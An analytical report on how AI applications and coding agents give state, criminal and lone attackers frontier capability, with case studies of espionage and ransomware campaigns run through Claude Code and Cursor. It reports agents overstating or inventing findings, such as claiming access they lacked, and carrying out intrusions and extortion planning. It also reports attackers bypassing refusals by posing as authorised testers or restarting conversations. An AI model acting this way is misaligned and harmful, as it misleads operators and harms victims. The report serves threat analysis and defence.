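# AI applications as a route by which adversaries obtain frontier capabilities

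## How an application turns a model into usable capability

AI applications are the products through which most people use advanced AI models. They include chatbots such as ChatGPT; coding assistants such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, which write and run programs on the user's own computer; and agent platforms, where a user sets up one or more AI agents to carry out long tasks with little direction. Only a handful of companies can train a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, but using one takes little more than a subscription. Some of those who subscribe, or find a way around subscribing, are people these companies would never knowingly serve.

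Diffusion is the spread of a capability from its developers to everyone else. The concern here is diffusion to adversaries, meaning states, criminals and lone individuals, who want different things from an AI product. A state's hackers can already write malicious software, but they may want to work faster or use a model that its maker does not sell in their country. Criminals want a tool that earns more than it costs. A lone individual may have a motive but no training, and so need help at every step.

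Uplift is how much more someone achieves with an AI tool than without it. If a chatbot only repeats what a search engine would have turned up in ten minutes, the uplift is small, however fluent the answer. Uplift is harder to measure than a model's score on a benchmark (a standard test), because someone has to find comparable people and watch them attempt the same task without the tool.

### Chips, model, scaffold, product

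The bottom layer is the chips, mostly graphics processors in data centres, which do the arithmetic. The model runs on these chips. It is a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, which training has set so that the model turns input text into useful output text. By itself, a model cannot open a file or visit a website, and it retains nothing from one request to the next.

The scaffold, which developers also call a harness, is ordinary software around the model that makes up for this. Help Net Security's *Nearly half of open-source AI projects never reach production* (2026), which describes a Mozilla report, lists its components: orchestration, tools, memory, a place to execute code, permissions, identity, and ways to evaluate and observe what the agent does. The product is the top layer, with its interface, accounts, prices and terms of use. "Application layer" means these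 products, as distinct from the models and chips beneath them.

One company may own several layers, as Anthropic does with the Claude models and Claude Code. But many products are wrappers, whose main capability comes from a model that someone else made, and a wrapper can itself become part of another product. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (Foster, 2025) describes translation services that run on a foundation model and that a cloud company may then bundle into a larger service. The user of that larger service may have no contract with the model's maker, who may not know that the user exists.

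### One request in a chatbot and in a coding assistant

Suppose a payroll program gives the wrong total and its owner types the problem into a plain chatbot. The chatbot adds her message to the conversation so far, puts the company's standing instructions in front, and sends the whole text through an API, the interface a program uses to send requests to a model on the supplier's servers. It also sends an API key, a secret string that identifies the paying customer. The model generates a reply one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, the chatbot displays it, and the exchange ends. If the reply contains corrected code, she has to find the right file, paste the code in and run the program. If the program fails again, she has to come back with the error message.

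A coding assistant can start from the same sentence and the same model. The scaffold sends the model her request and a list of tools for reading files, editing files and running commands. The model's first output might be a short plan and an instruction, in a fixed format, to read the file that computes the totals. The scaffold opens the file, adds its contents to the conversation and sends everything back. The model then outputs an edit and a command to run the program, which the scaffold carries out. If the total is still wrong, the scaffold includes it and any error messages in the next request, and the model generates a different edit. Her one sentence may lead to thirty requests, because the loop continues until the program works, a limit on steps or spending is reached, or the assistant needs her permission to go on.

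The assistant has taken the steps she would have had to take herself, and it has also tested whether the model's output was right. The test makes repeated attempts useful. If each attempt succeeds 30% of the time and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. Real attempts are not independent. A model tends to repeat its mistakes, which lowers that chance, though error messages can help it correct them, which raises it. Without a test, the user would have five candidate answers and no way to pick the right one. This is one reason to expect agents to do best at work such as programming, where running the code quickly shows whether it works.

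An assessment of the model alone misses part of what the user gets. Ansari (2026) goes further in *Beyond Training*, a study of how governments might regulate models in use, and argues that an agent's capability lies in the scaffold as much as in the model. That is too strong as a general rule, because a loop helps only if the model can use the error messages it receives. The loop also changes what a supplier can observe. Thirty small technical requests, most of which any programmer might send, can reveal less about the purpose of the work than one plain question to a chatbot.

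### Three ways in which a product gets its model

Most commercial products use a model through a paid API. The model supplier keeps the weights on its own servers and can see the text of each request, its key, and the volume and timing of the traffic. It can refuse a request, slow an account down or cancel the key. It can also withdraw the model from everyone. *What “Open-Weight AI” Means*, a newsletter article, describes how, when Anthropic retired two Claude models, every application that called them had to migrate or break. The supplier often doesn't know who the end user is. If a wrapper has ten thousand customers, their requests may all arrive under the wrapper company's key, and only that company can tell them apart.

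The second source is downloaded weights. Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* credits DeepSeek, Alibaba, Mistral and Meta with popularizing open-weight models. Anyone who downloads such a model can modify it and run it on private machines, where nobody else sees the requests, and the developer cannot recall the file. The safeguards are easy to bypass because no one controls access, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. Fine-tuning, or further training, can stop a model from refusing harmful requests. Ansari rated twenty mechanisms for monitoring, verifying or restricting the use of models and found that fifteen already have some commercial technology behind them, but rated none adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. A thief who copied a closed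 model's weights would be in much the same position as someone who had downloaded an open model.

Many people who use open-weight models don't run the models themselves but pay a hosting company for access through an API. The host can see requests and close accounts much as the supplier of a closed model can, but a customer it turns away can look for the identical model at another host.

Resold or stolen access is the third route. A thief may use someone else's API key, which bills the victim, who can cancel the key after discovering the charges. Or a relay service may pass many users' requests to the model through a pool of accounts that it controls. Unlike with downloaded weights, the supplier still runs the model and can see every request, but the account is not in the actual user's name. The supplier can close the account but cannot easily reach the user, who may return the same day through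 another account in the pool. The relay operator sees both the user and the requests, and has a business reason to keep serving that user.

### Skill, labour, access and money

An application can lower four barriers between a person and a result, the most obvious of which is skill. Someone who cannot program can describe a program to a coding assistant and receive one that runs. Applications lower the skill barrier most when users can easily tell whether the result is good, because otherwise the assistant's mistakes go unnoticed.

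Labour matters even to experts, because their hours are limited. An agent can do the tedious part of a skilled attacker's or analyst's work overnight, in as many copies as the available chips and budget allow. Access depends on permission, which a supplier can withhold by not selling in a country, banning a user, or training its model to refuse certain requests. A relay service can get round the first two restrictions, and a product that runs on a modified open-weight model can get round all three.

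The fourth barrier is money. According to Help Net Security's account of the Mozilla report, the list price of the cheapest model with roughly the ability of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, fell 50-fold in 36 months, from about $20 to $0.40 per million tokens. The money that paid for one attempt at that level three years ago now pays for fifty. GPT-4's level is now far below the frontier, so the figure does not mean that the best models have become fifty times cheaper.

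Removing one barrier to using a model can leave others in place. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, is free to download, but its files total about 1.56 terabytes, and the configuration that Mozilla lists for running it needs 64 or more specialised chips, as Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind frontier US* reports. A lone individual who has the weights probably cannot use them without paying a host, but a state agency with its own data centre does not need one.

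### What scaffolds and extra computation add to a fixed model

Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google DeepMind, collect evidence in *Position* that an application can add a good deal to what a model can already do. They call improvements that do not come from a better base model "non-model gains" and sort them by cause. Inference gain comes from spending more computation when the model is used. Systems gain comes from tools, elaborate prompts, scaffolds and fine-tuning for a narrow purpose. Asset gain comes from combining a model with something restricted, such as a government's file of undisclosed software flaws. Few actors hold such assets, and Goemans and colleagues admit that secrecy makes the size of this gain very hard to estimate.

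Their main example of a systems gain is Big Sleep, which Google built by giving a language model a code browser and a debugger (a tool for stepping through a running program). They describe Big Sleep as the first language-model agent to discover a zero-day, a security flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. They add that many outside groups have built systems for finding flaws, and that a scaffold spreads freely once people know how to build it.

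The inference gains come with better numbers. One of their examples is a method that Venkatraman, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Self-Aggregation Unlocks Deep Thinking in Large Language Models*, tested on Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. This is an open-weight model from Alibaba with four billion parameters, small enough for a good personal computer. The method leaves the weights alone and works as follows:

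1. The model answers the same question 16 times, which gives 16 candidate solutions.
2. The software draws 16 random groups of four from these candidates.
3. For each group, the model receives the question and the four candidates and writes an improved solution. This gives 16 new candidates.
4. The software repeats the second and third steps, for ten rounds in all, and then picks one of the final candidates at random.

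That is about 160 solutions (16 × 10) for each question instead of one. On AIME-25, a set of 30 competition math problems, the model's score rose from 43.91% to 73.18%, or from about 13 problems to about 22. On LiveCodeBench-v6, a set of 1,055 programming problems, it rose from 49.63% to 56.72%, or about 75 more problems. Venkatraman and colleagues report that the small model now matched, and in some cases beat, stronger reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini.

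The comparison somewhat favours the small model, because the stronger models were run without the method. Recombination also does not account for all of the gain. With the same budget, taking the most common answer raised the small model's score on AIME-25 to 68.33%, achieving more than four-fifths of the full method's gain. On HMMT-25, another mathematics competition, voting raised the score only from 27.17% to 35.00%, against 47.55% for the full method. Venkatraman and colleagues found that the final score approaches the share of questions for which at least one candidate in the pool is correct. They treat that share as an upper bound, so even ten rounds of recombination will not help much if the model never hits on the right idea.

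An outsider can get such gains from a closed model too. Venkatraman and colleagues applied the same procedure to Gemini 3 Flash, one of Google's cheaper models, using the public API and only the reasoning summaries that Google shows customers. The model's score on ARC-AGI-2, a test of visual puzzles, rose from 37.78% to 59.31%, higher than that of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, at roughly a tenth of the cost. A supplier that tested such a model before release by asking each question once would underestimate what its customers could do with it.

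All these are tests of puzzles, mathematics and code. They measure what a system can do, with no human user to compare, so they are no direct evidence of uplift. Goemans and colleagues also make a concession that anyone worried about applications should keep in mind: the bulk of systems that run on frontier models do not advance the frontier in any meaningful way. Standard tools and prompting tricks are everywhere by now, and they do not change how dangerous the underlying model is. Goemans and colleagues take up a related objection, that many of the striking demonstrations, Big Sleep among them, used models at or near the frontier, so that the model remains the thing to control. They reply that even if the ceiling stays where it is, the floor rises, and more people can reach a dangerous result. (Their remedy is to add oversight of systems, companies, agents and cloud providers to oversight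 of models.)

A product can matter a great deal to an adversary without advancing the frontier of AI. For example, a plain wrapper that gives a banned user access to last year's model considerably expands what that user can do.

### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

An adversary who chooses weights that nobody can monitor gives up some capability. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* summarises the latest general measurement of this gap, by the research engineer Sebastian Raschka. For each open-weight model, Raschka measures how long before its release a closed model had reached the same score, using one fixed version of an index so that changes to the test do not distort the result. The lag at release has mostly been between two and six months; it was 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and 175 for Amazon's Ergo. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1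 Pro, scored 337 points, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

Other general estimates are similar. The research institute Epoch AI found that the lag averaged four months between January and May 2026. Tom's Hardware reports that Mozilla estimated 4.4 months, using data on the length of tasks that models can complete.

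In cybersecurity the lag looks longer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of the institute's findings, puts it at six to seven months as of October 2026, when the best open-weight model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested its predecessor, GLM-5.2, released in June. GLM-5.2 performed about as well on narrow cyber tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, and about as well on longer exercises in simulated networks as Opus 4.5, released the previous November. These results imply a lag of four to seven months, compared with six to ten in AISI's earlier internal tests. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest cyber capabilities of any open-weight model at its release but was still significantly less capable than the best closed American models.

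The general figures for the lag may be too short. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public benchmarks with private ones and concluded that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. However, it also warns that some hosting companies run open-weight models badly, which would exaggerate the gap. Hardware matters more for an adversary. Mozilla's four-month figure compares only hosted models. On its chart of models people can run themselves, the best open-weight model that fits on one server is 10 points below the top, and the best that fits on a single graphics processor is 23 points below. So anyone without a data centre has to choose between using a hosted model, which lags by a few months and lets the host see the requests, and running a considerably weaker model privately.

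Even a model half a year behind the frontier may be capable enough for an adversary's purposes. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had produced working attacks on six releases of Firefox, at roughly $1,000 each. The model worked from security fixes that developers had published but not yet shipped to users.

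## A Chinese state group's espionage campaign with Claude Code

State hackers can run open-weight models in private, but the group in the best-known case so far did not. In September 2025 it was using Claude Code, whose traffic Anthropic could monitor. Most of what the public knows about the operation comes from Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The company attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it calls GTG-1002. (GTG stands for Generative Threat Group, Anthropic's label for actors it has observed abusing AI.)

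The group targeted roughly 30 organisations in several countries, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic has not named the organisations. Most attempts failed, but Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of intrusions, and The Wall Street Journal's *Chinese Hackers Used Anthropic's AI to Automate Cyberattacks* (2025) reports as many as four. Anthropic told the newspaper that the group had not broken into the US government, but would not say whether it had tried.

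Logan Graham, who runs the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous capabilities, testified under oath about the case that December. According to the hearing record, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (House Committee on Homeland Security, 2026), Anthropic detected the campaign within two weeks of the first confirmed attack. Over the next ten days, it banned the accounts and warned the affected organisations.

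### What Claude did and what people decided

Anthropic divides the operation into six phases. People began by entering a target. Claude then surveyed the target's systems, often while working on several other targets, and catalogued services, login mechanisms and possible weak points. In the third phase, it looked for a usable flaw, wrote code to exploit it, checked that the code would work, and produced a report. A human operator read the report and decided whether to go ahead with the attack.

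Once inside a network, Claude collected passwords and certificates and tried them on other systems to learn where each one worked. The operators reviewed what it had found and authorised access to particularly sensitive systems. Anthropic found that Claude acted most autonomously in the fifth phase, data collection. At one technology company, Claude searched the databases, extracted records and sorted them by their value as intelligence, and a person approved the final selection. The sixth phase, documentation, ran alongside the others. Claude kept files on what it had found and done so that an operator could resume after a break or hand over to a colleague. Anthropic has some evidence that the group later passed its access to other teams for longer-term spying.

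Two examples show how Claude and the operator divided the work. To find and exploit a flaw, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. To extract a database, Claude worked for two to six hours and the operator for five to twenty minutes.

These times are relevant to the most quoted number in the case, that AI did 80 to 90% of the work. Anthropic has described this number in several ways. Its report says AI did 80 to 90% of the "tactical" work, a share the company inferred from the pace of the operation, the volume of requests and the patterns of activity. Its web summary says AI did 80 to 90% of the whole campaign, with people making perhaps four to six critical decisions in each hacking campaign. Graham's written testimony says Claude automated 80 to 90% of the tasks, and that in the rest people reviewed its output and gave it directions.

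These are different quantities. If the figure measured time, the two worked examples would put the human share at only about 3 to 5%, so either the operators spent far more time on other parts of the campaign or the figure measures something else. Anthropic has not published a count from which an outsider could work it out. None of the definitions mentions the labour of building the system that ran the attacks. CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* reports that both Anthropic and outside experts said effective attacks of this kind still need skilled people.

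Graham also preliminarily estimated that Claude, under one operator, did the work of a ten-person team. Anthropic had no comparable team working without AI to check this estimate against. Its web summary first gave the speed as "thousands of requests per second", which Anthropic corrected within a day to thousands of requests at the peak, often several per second. Even the corrected rate is far too fast for a person typing each request.

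Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally made them up, for example by reporting passwords that did not work or presenting public information as a secret discovery. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told The Wall Street Journal that Claude would claim to have entered an internal system when it had not. The operators therefore had to check every result, which reduced the time they saved.

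### The model, the coding assistant, the connectors and the framework

The model wrote the exploit code, interpreted each system's responses and identified which stolen records looked valuable. Claude Code ran the loop that executed the model's commands and returned the results to it, as it does for any programmer. The operators got past Claude's safeguards by misrepresenting the purpose of the work.

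The group used the Model Context Protocol (MCP) to give Claude Code hacking tools, which a coding assistant does not come with. Anthropic published MCP in November 2024 as an open standard for connecting AI applications to other software. A developer writes a small program, called an MCP server, around a tool such as a calendar or a database. When an AI application connects, the server sends it a list of available actions, with a description of each and the inputs it requires. The application offers these actions to the model alongside its existing tools and passes any call for one of them to the server, which carries it out. Any application that follows the standard can use any MCP server, so developers don't have to write a new connector for every pairing of application and tool.

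GTG-1002's servers let Claude run commands on dedicated machines, operate a web browser, analyse code and check whether an exploit had worked. The servers relied mostly on free, open-source programs for penetration testing, which means attacking a system with the owner's permission to find its weaknesses. Anthropic mentions network scanners, password crackers and tools for attacking databases.

The attackers' own contribution was the framework that tied these parts together. It divided each operation into technical tasks for many copies of Claude, tracked each attack's progress, moved the attack from one phase to the next and combined results from sessions spread over several days. Anthropic found that the group had put its development work into this integration and hardly any into new ways of breaking in.

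Without the model, the group would have been left with automated testing tools of a kind attackers have had for decades. Without the framework, an operator would have had to steer each session by hand, much as Anthropic had seen in criminal cases earlier that summer. Claude Code and MCP were probably the easiest parts to replace, since a competent team could write its own loop and connectors. Using them saved the group that work, and many ordinary users had already tested them. Nobody has measured how much slower the campaign would have been without them.

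### The critics' case

Within days, security researchers began to criticize the report, mainly because almost nothing in it could be checked. Investigators of an intrusion normally publish indicators of compromise, as University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* explains. These are traces, such as web addresses or the digital fingerprints of malicious files, that other defenders can look for in their own networks. Anthropic published none and did not name the tools. BleepingComputer, a security news site, asked for technical details and got no answer. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* contrasts this with the security firm Volexity's report from the previous month on another group with suspected links to China. Volexity published indicators and inferred the group's use of language models from evidence such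 as the tempo of its campaigns and some nonsensical decisions.

Anthropic remains the sole source for nearly every detail of GTG-1002. The campaign's entry in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, appears to rest on Anthropic's account. SC Media noted at the time of its report that no government intelligence agency had publicly backed the attribution. China's foreign ministry said the accusation was made without evidence, according to the Washington Examiner's *State-sponsored Chinese hackers used American AI technology to carry out cybercrimes*.

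Graham answered part of this in his testimony to Congress. He said the attribution rested on the network the attackers had used to hide their location, targets that matched known Chinese interests, and working hours that followed the Chinese day, including lunch breaks and national holidays. He also said that Anthropic had taken steps to share technical indicators with partners, including other AI companies. Those companies may therefore have been able to check parts of the account, but the public still can't. Sworn testimony deserves more weight than a blog post, though Graham worked for the company that published the post.

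Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of scaring people with dubious studies so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. Anthropic does have political interests in the case, which Graham used in the same testimony to argue for restricting chip exports to China. Those interests are a reason to want independent confirmation, but they are weak evidence that the campaign did not happen, particularly as the disclosure also showed that Anthropic's product had helped foreign spies.

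Other critics accepted that the events happened but doubted their importance. Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) points out that the tools had existed for years and that defenders could already detect them easily. "The threat actors aren't inventing something new here," the independent researcher Kevin Beaumont told the site. Anthropic agrees that the techniques were familiar, but its argument is about how much human labour the attack required. The use of ordinary tools supports that argument, because any other group can get them too.

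The low success rate, which SC Media puts at roughly 10 to 17%, is harder to interpret because nobody knows how many of the same 30 targets a conventional team would have entered in the same time. Even at a low rate, the attempts may still be worthwhile if each failure takes an operator only minutes.

The 90% figure is the share of the work done by the model, and doesn't measure how often that work was any good. Dan Tentler, who founded the security company Phobos Group, misread it when he asked Ars Technica why models would give attackers what they want 90% of the time when everyone else gets flattery, refusals and nonsense. Later evidence also counts against his more general doubt that attackers could get so much out of these models. By October 2026, even an open-weight model had produced working attacks on Firefox.

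A later case partly supports both sides. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, investigated a Chinese-speaking attacker who ran models from the Chinese company DeepSeek through a free agent platform. The agent chose targets using a search engine for internet-exposed systems, found attack tools and started attacks without human intervention. This is independent evidence that attackers other than GTG-1002 work this way, and without Claude. But the agent did not break into any system. *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own*, a summary by the university security centre UT Austin RSOC, reports that the attacker tried more than 460 targets and compromised all three confirmed victims manually. Unit 42 nevertheless judged that the agent had failed narrowly, because weaker default settings on the targets would have let it in.

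### A Russian operation and a group in Changsha

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The attackers in the hacking cases used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and none used Fable or Mythos, the company's most capable model families.

GTG-20006 is a Russian espionage operation. Anthropic's attribution agrees with public reporting that links the operation to Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for a hacking group that the American and British governments say is part of Russia's foreign intelligence service. Anthropic counts more than 20 target organisations, including those that appeared only in planning or reconnaissance. Most were government, military, diplomatic and defence-industry bodies in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe.

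This operation got much further than most of GTG-1002's attempts, which failed. The operators copied mailboxes in bulk from at least two makers of drone components. They stole the complete software development kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days working out how the product was built. They took mail records from at least eight organisations by targeting accounts on Microsoft's cloud email service. They also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority.

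AI also helped GTG-20006 keep its malware usable. Espionage groups have traditionally used malware until security products could recognise it, then had to pay for a replacement. GTG-20006's agents monitored whether security products had detected its malware, and if so, modified and redeployed it. People intervened mainly to revise the "skills", files of reusable instructions for Claude Code, that drove this and other workflows. Anthropic argues that such automation shifts the cost back onto defenders, though it adds "at least in theory" and gives no figures for how quickly the modified malware got past security products.

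GTG-10007 looks less like an intelligence service. Its operators speak Chinese and probably live in Changsha, the capital of Hunan province. Two were undergraduates at a university's school of computer and communication engineering. One had interned at Sangfor, a Chinese security company, and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another, QiAnXin. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* credits the group's search for new flaws to the two undergraduates, but Anthropic describes them as two of several operators.

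The group targeted roughly fifty organisations, in fields from education and retail to energy and finance, as well as government agencies in several regions. It took bulk student data from an education-technology company, entered a retailer's live systems and retrieved citizen records from a Southeast Asian government agency. But Anthropic reports that the operators' hands-on work focused exclusively on victims inside China. Both statements can be true only if agents collected the foreign records with little help from the operators. A focus on domestic victims is also odd for a group engaged in foreign espionage.

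GTG-10007 used agents to search for unknown flaws in network and security products. The agents took apart the products' software, proposed possible flaws, wrote code to exploit them and tested the code on copies in the group's own lab, revising it until something worked. One workflow produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. Anthropic says the group validated several flaws in a major security product, but does not say how many of the possible zero-days were real. Another thirteen agents ran on a schedule to gather public material, such as American military contract notices, and some of this work continued while the operators were away.

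### Has every class of actor adopted the method?

Anthropic claims that GTG-1002's operating model has "proliferated across every class of actors we investigated". The claim holds if it means that each class includes at least one case in which agents carried out much of an attack while people chose the targets and reviewed the results. Besides a state service and the Changsha group, the company describes data thieves linked to the criminal collective ShinyHunters and a lone political activist. In one theft lasting about 34 hours, the ShinyHunters affiliates used agents for nearly all the work of taking more than 2,100 sets of access tokens, which let the holder into an account without a password.

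How common the method is within any class remains unknown. Anthropic chose these cases because they were the most notable and novel it had, and says they are not typical misuse. It does not report how many attackers it examined or how many used AI only for advice or small pieces of code.

The human role also varied more between groups than a single "operating model" suggests. GTG-1002's operators approved each escalation, GTG-20006's mostly maintained the instructions, and the Changsha group took a direct part in intrusions once it had access to a network. The attackers also may not have learned from one another, since Claude Code comes with much of the necessary tooling and anyone can download attack frameworks that supply more.

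Anthropic also concludes that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. Neither operation is good evidence for that, because Midnight Blizzard was breaking into well-defended networks long before coding assistants existed, and at least some of the Changsha operators had training in computing or security. AI seems to have helped people who were already skilled work faster and run more operations at once.

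The evidence for GTG-20006 is easier to check than the evidence for GTG-1002. Anthropic has now published indicators of compromise and named the malware, so defenders can search their own networks for it. Anthropic also cites a July 2026 Microsoft report on one of the operation's methods, reaching guests' devices through hotel Wi-Fi. Such checks can confirm that the intrusions took place, but readers would still have to rely largely on Anthropic's account of how the agents and operators divided the work.

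## Unskilled attackers with Claude Code, Codex and Cursor

When Anthropic disclosed the GTG-1002 campaign in November 2025, it warned that less experienced groups could now potentially carry out large attacks in the same way. Ten months later, it reported that some individuals had sustained campaigns against several victims, work that would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. Outsiders cannot easily check this because they can't see what those individuals asked Claude to do. But coding assistants also keep logs on the user's computer, and in 2026 a lone attacker and a ransomware gang each left these logs where other people could find them.

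### One man and a stolen copy of Claude Code

*Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies*, published in June 2026 by the malware research group OALABS, describes the larger set of logs. An acquaintance of the group had discovered an intruder using a server to attack other organisations. The intruder had put full copies of Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, on the server. Before cleaning up, the acquaintance downloaded the intruder's working directory, which held more than 1,000 sessions. These included the intruder's prompts, the tools the agents had used, the models' written reasoning and a record of the requests that safeguards had blocked.

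He did almost all of his hacking through Claude, with very short prompts. He would paste in a list of addresses and add "recon this", according to SlashGear's *AI Let An Amateur Hacker Breach 14 Companies With Incredibly Simple Prompts*. Claude then found which services on those machines were reachable from the internet, looked up known flaws in them, wrote code to exploit the flaws, checked that it had access and copied out data and passwords. After each break-in, it wrote a report on how it had got in and what the data might be worth. The files document breaches of at least 14 companies.

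OALABS concluded that the agent supplied much of the structure and technical skill that the attacker seemed to lack. His carelessness supports that view. He asked the stolen copy of Claude to improve his résumé, which gave his full name, location and education. Later, while checking whether someone had broken into one of his machines, he confirmed his home internet address to the agent. The researchers believe he is a young man in Addis Ababa.

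The attacker may not have been a complete beginner. His copy of Claude Code had belonged to a software developer who designed websites with it. An intruder got into the developer's server on February 2, 2026, and two weeks later copied everything on it to a machine that the attacker controlled. OALABS could date these events because the intruder had used Claude to carry them out. The working directory also contained other stolen copies of Claude. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* points out that this suggests he routinely took over other people's assistants. Either he already knew something about breaking into servers, or an assistant he had stolen earlier broke in for him. The thefts presumably also spared him from paying for a subscription in his own name.

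The safeguards rarely got in his way. Claude (running the Opus 4.5 model) recorded nine policy violations and Codex recorded one, or about one per hundred sessions. He presented his requests as part of an authorised red-team exercise, a mock attack that a company orders to test its own defences. When blocked, he softened his wording and repeated the claim. Most blocks came when he asked how to make money from the stolen data, and the models often identified this as unlikely to be part of a real exercise. He eventually got suggestions that included extortion, selling the data and stealing funds directly. Claude also ranked the victims by how much they might pay, in a report titled "Goldmine".

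OALABS ran into several policy violations itself while having Claude build a program to read the logs. For this reason, one of its researchers argues against stricter refusals. He thinks they would mostly obstruct legitimate testers, while attackers could do the same work with less restrictive models such as Kimi. He may be right, but this attacker could have achieved less with a different model. The agent Unit 42 observed, which used DeepSeek's models, did not break into any system by itself.

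Nothing in the logs confirms that he earned any money. His best chance was a machine that routed bitcoin payments, with a wallet holding about 69.7 bitcoin, or roughly $4 million. The file containing the wallet's keys was encrypted. HEAL Security reports that he had Claude design a way to split the password guessing across fourteen machines he had already broken into, but he did not get the coins. He could have been paid for something else outside these sessions. Still, collecting a ransom or finding a buyer means dealing with other people, and an agent that is good at exploiting servers may not help much with that.

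### The Aur0ra gang and Cursor

The second set of logs comes from Aur0ra, a Russian-speaking ransomware gang that began claiming victims in 2026. The company Gambit Security found 28 chat sessions between the gang's hackers and Cursor's agent on a server that the gang had accidentally exposed to the internet. Gambit says the agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Reuters also reviewed parts of the logs, and its report, which Business Standard carried in August 2026, says the hackers used Cursor to help break into at least seven companies between April 8 and May 21. Reuters identified six of them, including a Belgian maker of cleaning products, a German manufacturer of garage doors and a large title insurer in Louisiana.

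Other counts are higher, partly because they measure different things. Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actors Abuse Cursor Agent AI to Assist Ransomware Operations* gives Gambit's figure of ten victims, with the last activity on May 26. CloudSEK, another security company, traced activity against more than twenty organisations between April and July, according to UVCyber's *Threat advisory*. it-daily's *AI coding agent as a tool for real attacks* reports that the gang's own website lists 31 victims. These larger figures cover all of the gang's activity, and Cursor's agent did not necessarily take part in every attack.

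The hackers told the agent that the attacks were part of a simulation, and it carried out hundreds of malicious operations for them. Their commands were short, such as "Find any working passwords." The agent refused a few times, but the hackers almost always got past a refusal by starting a new conversation and stressing that it was all a test. The agent's reasoning at one point included "This is a test environment, so it is legal."

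OODA Loop's *Ransomware operator ran Cursor Agent inside ten victim networks* compares the operator to a junior intruder with a senior engineer on call. But the gang also had ransomware that worked on both Windows and Linux and made recovery difficult, so it had resources that the man in the OALABS case lacked. Its hackers could probably have done some of the work without Cursor, but more slowly.

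Eyal Sela, Gambit's director of threat intelligence, told Reuters that the agent "probably helps them get 30, 40, 50 percent faster" because it let them skip manual steps. Sela had studied the logs closely, so this is an informed guess, but neither he nor Reuters describes a comparison with similar attacks carried out without the agent. Reuters could not establish how much the agent had contributed to the break-ins.

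"50 percent faster" is also ambiguous. It could mean 50% more work per hour, which cuts a six-hour job to four hours, or half the time per job, which cuts it to three. Depending on the reading, Sela's range means the gang can do anywhere from 1.3 to 2 times as many jobs in the same time.

The saving may also apply to only part of an extortion attempt. If work inside the victim's network takes up 40% of the gang's time, halving it saves 20% overall. Infosecurity Magazine adds that the agent did not always succeed, and failed attempts take time too. An overall gain of a few tens of per cent seems plausible to me only as a rough figure for a gang that was already skilled at extortion.

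### When one company makes the product and another the model

GTG-1002 used Anthropic's model through Anthropic's own product, so one company could see the requests, refuse them and close the accounts. With Cursor, those abilities are split between companies.

Both companies may have records of the same session, but as with other wrappers, Anthropic may see only Cursor's API key and not the customer's identity. The logs that became public in this case came from the gang's own server, not from either company.

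Anthropic also trains Claude to refuse certain requests, and Cursor can add its own instructions or filters to block them. But a refusal has little effect if the user can try again in a new conversation, where the model has no record of it. Detecting a customer who keeps returning with the same rejected request requires comparing sessions across an account, which Cursor is probably better placed to do than Anthropic.

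Cursor can close a single customer's account. Unless Cursor passes on something that identifies its customers, Anthropic can only block individual requests, ask Cursor to act, or withdraw its models from Cursor altogether, a drastic step that would cut off every Cursor user to stop one gang. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it intended to withdraw its own models from Cursor after SpaceX bought the company.

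Cursor, SpaceX and Anthropic did not respond to Reuters, so it is unclear whether any of them noticed the attacks before Gambit did, or whether anyone closed the gang's accounts. Even when one company makes both the application and the model, a ban may miss the attacker. Anthropic makes both Claude Code and Claude, but the man in the OALABS case was using a developer's copy, so a ban would presumably have fallen on the developer.

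### How typical these attackers are

Both sets of logs became public because the attackers made mistakes. Careful attackers leave fewer logs for researchers to find, so recovered logs probably make attackers look less competent than they are on average.

Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* describes a larger collection with the same problem. Talos, Cisco's threat research group, gathered prompt logs and other files that attackers had left on machines running products such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that the attackers had all levels of skill and mostly used closed models. As in the other two cases, they could usually get past the safeguards simply by claiming to have permission.

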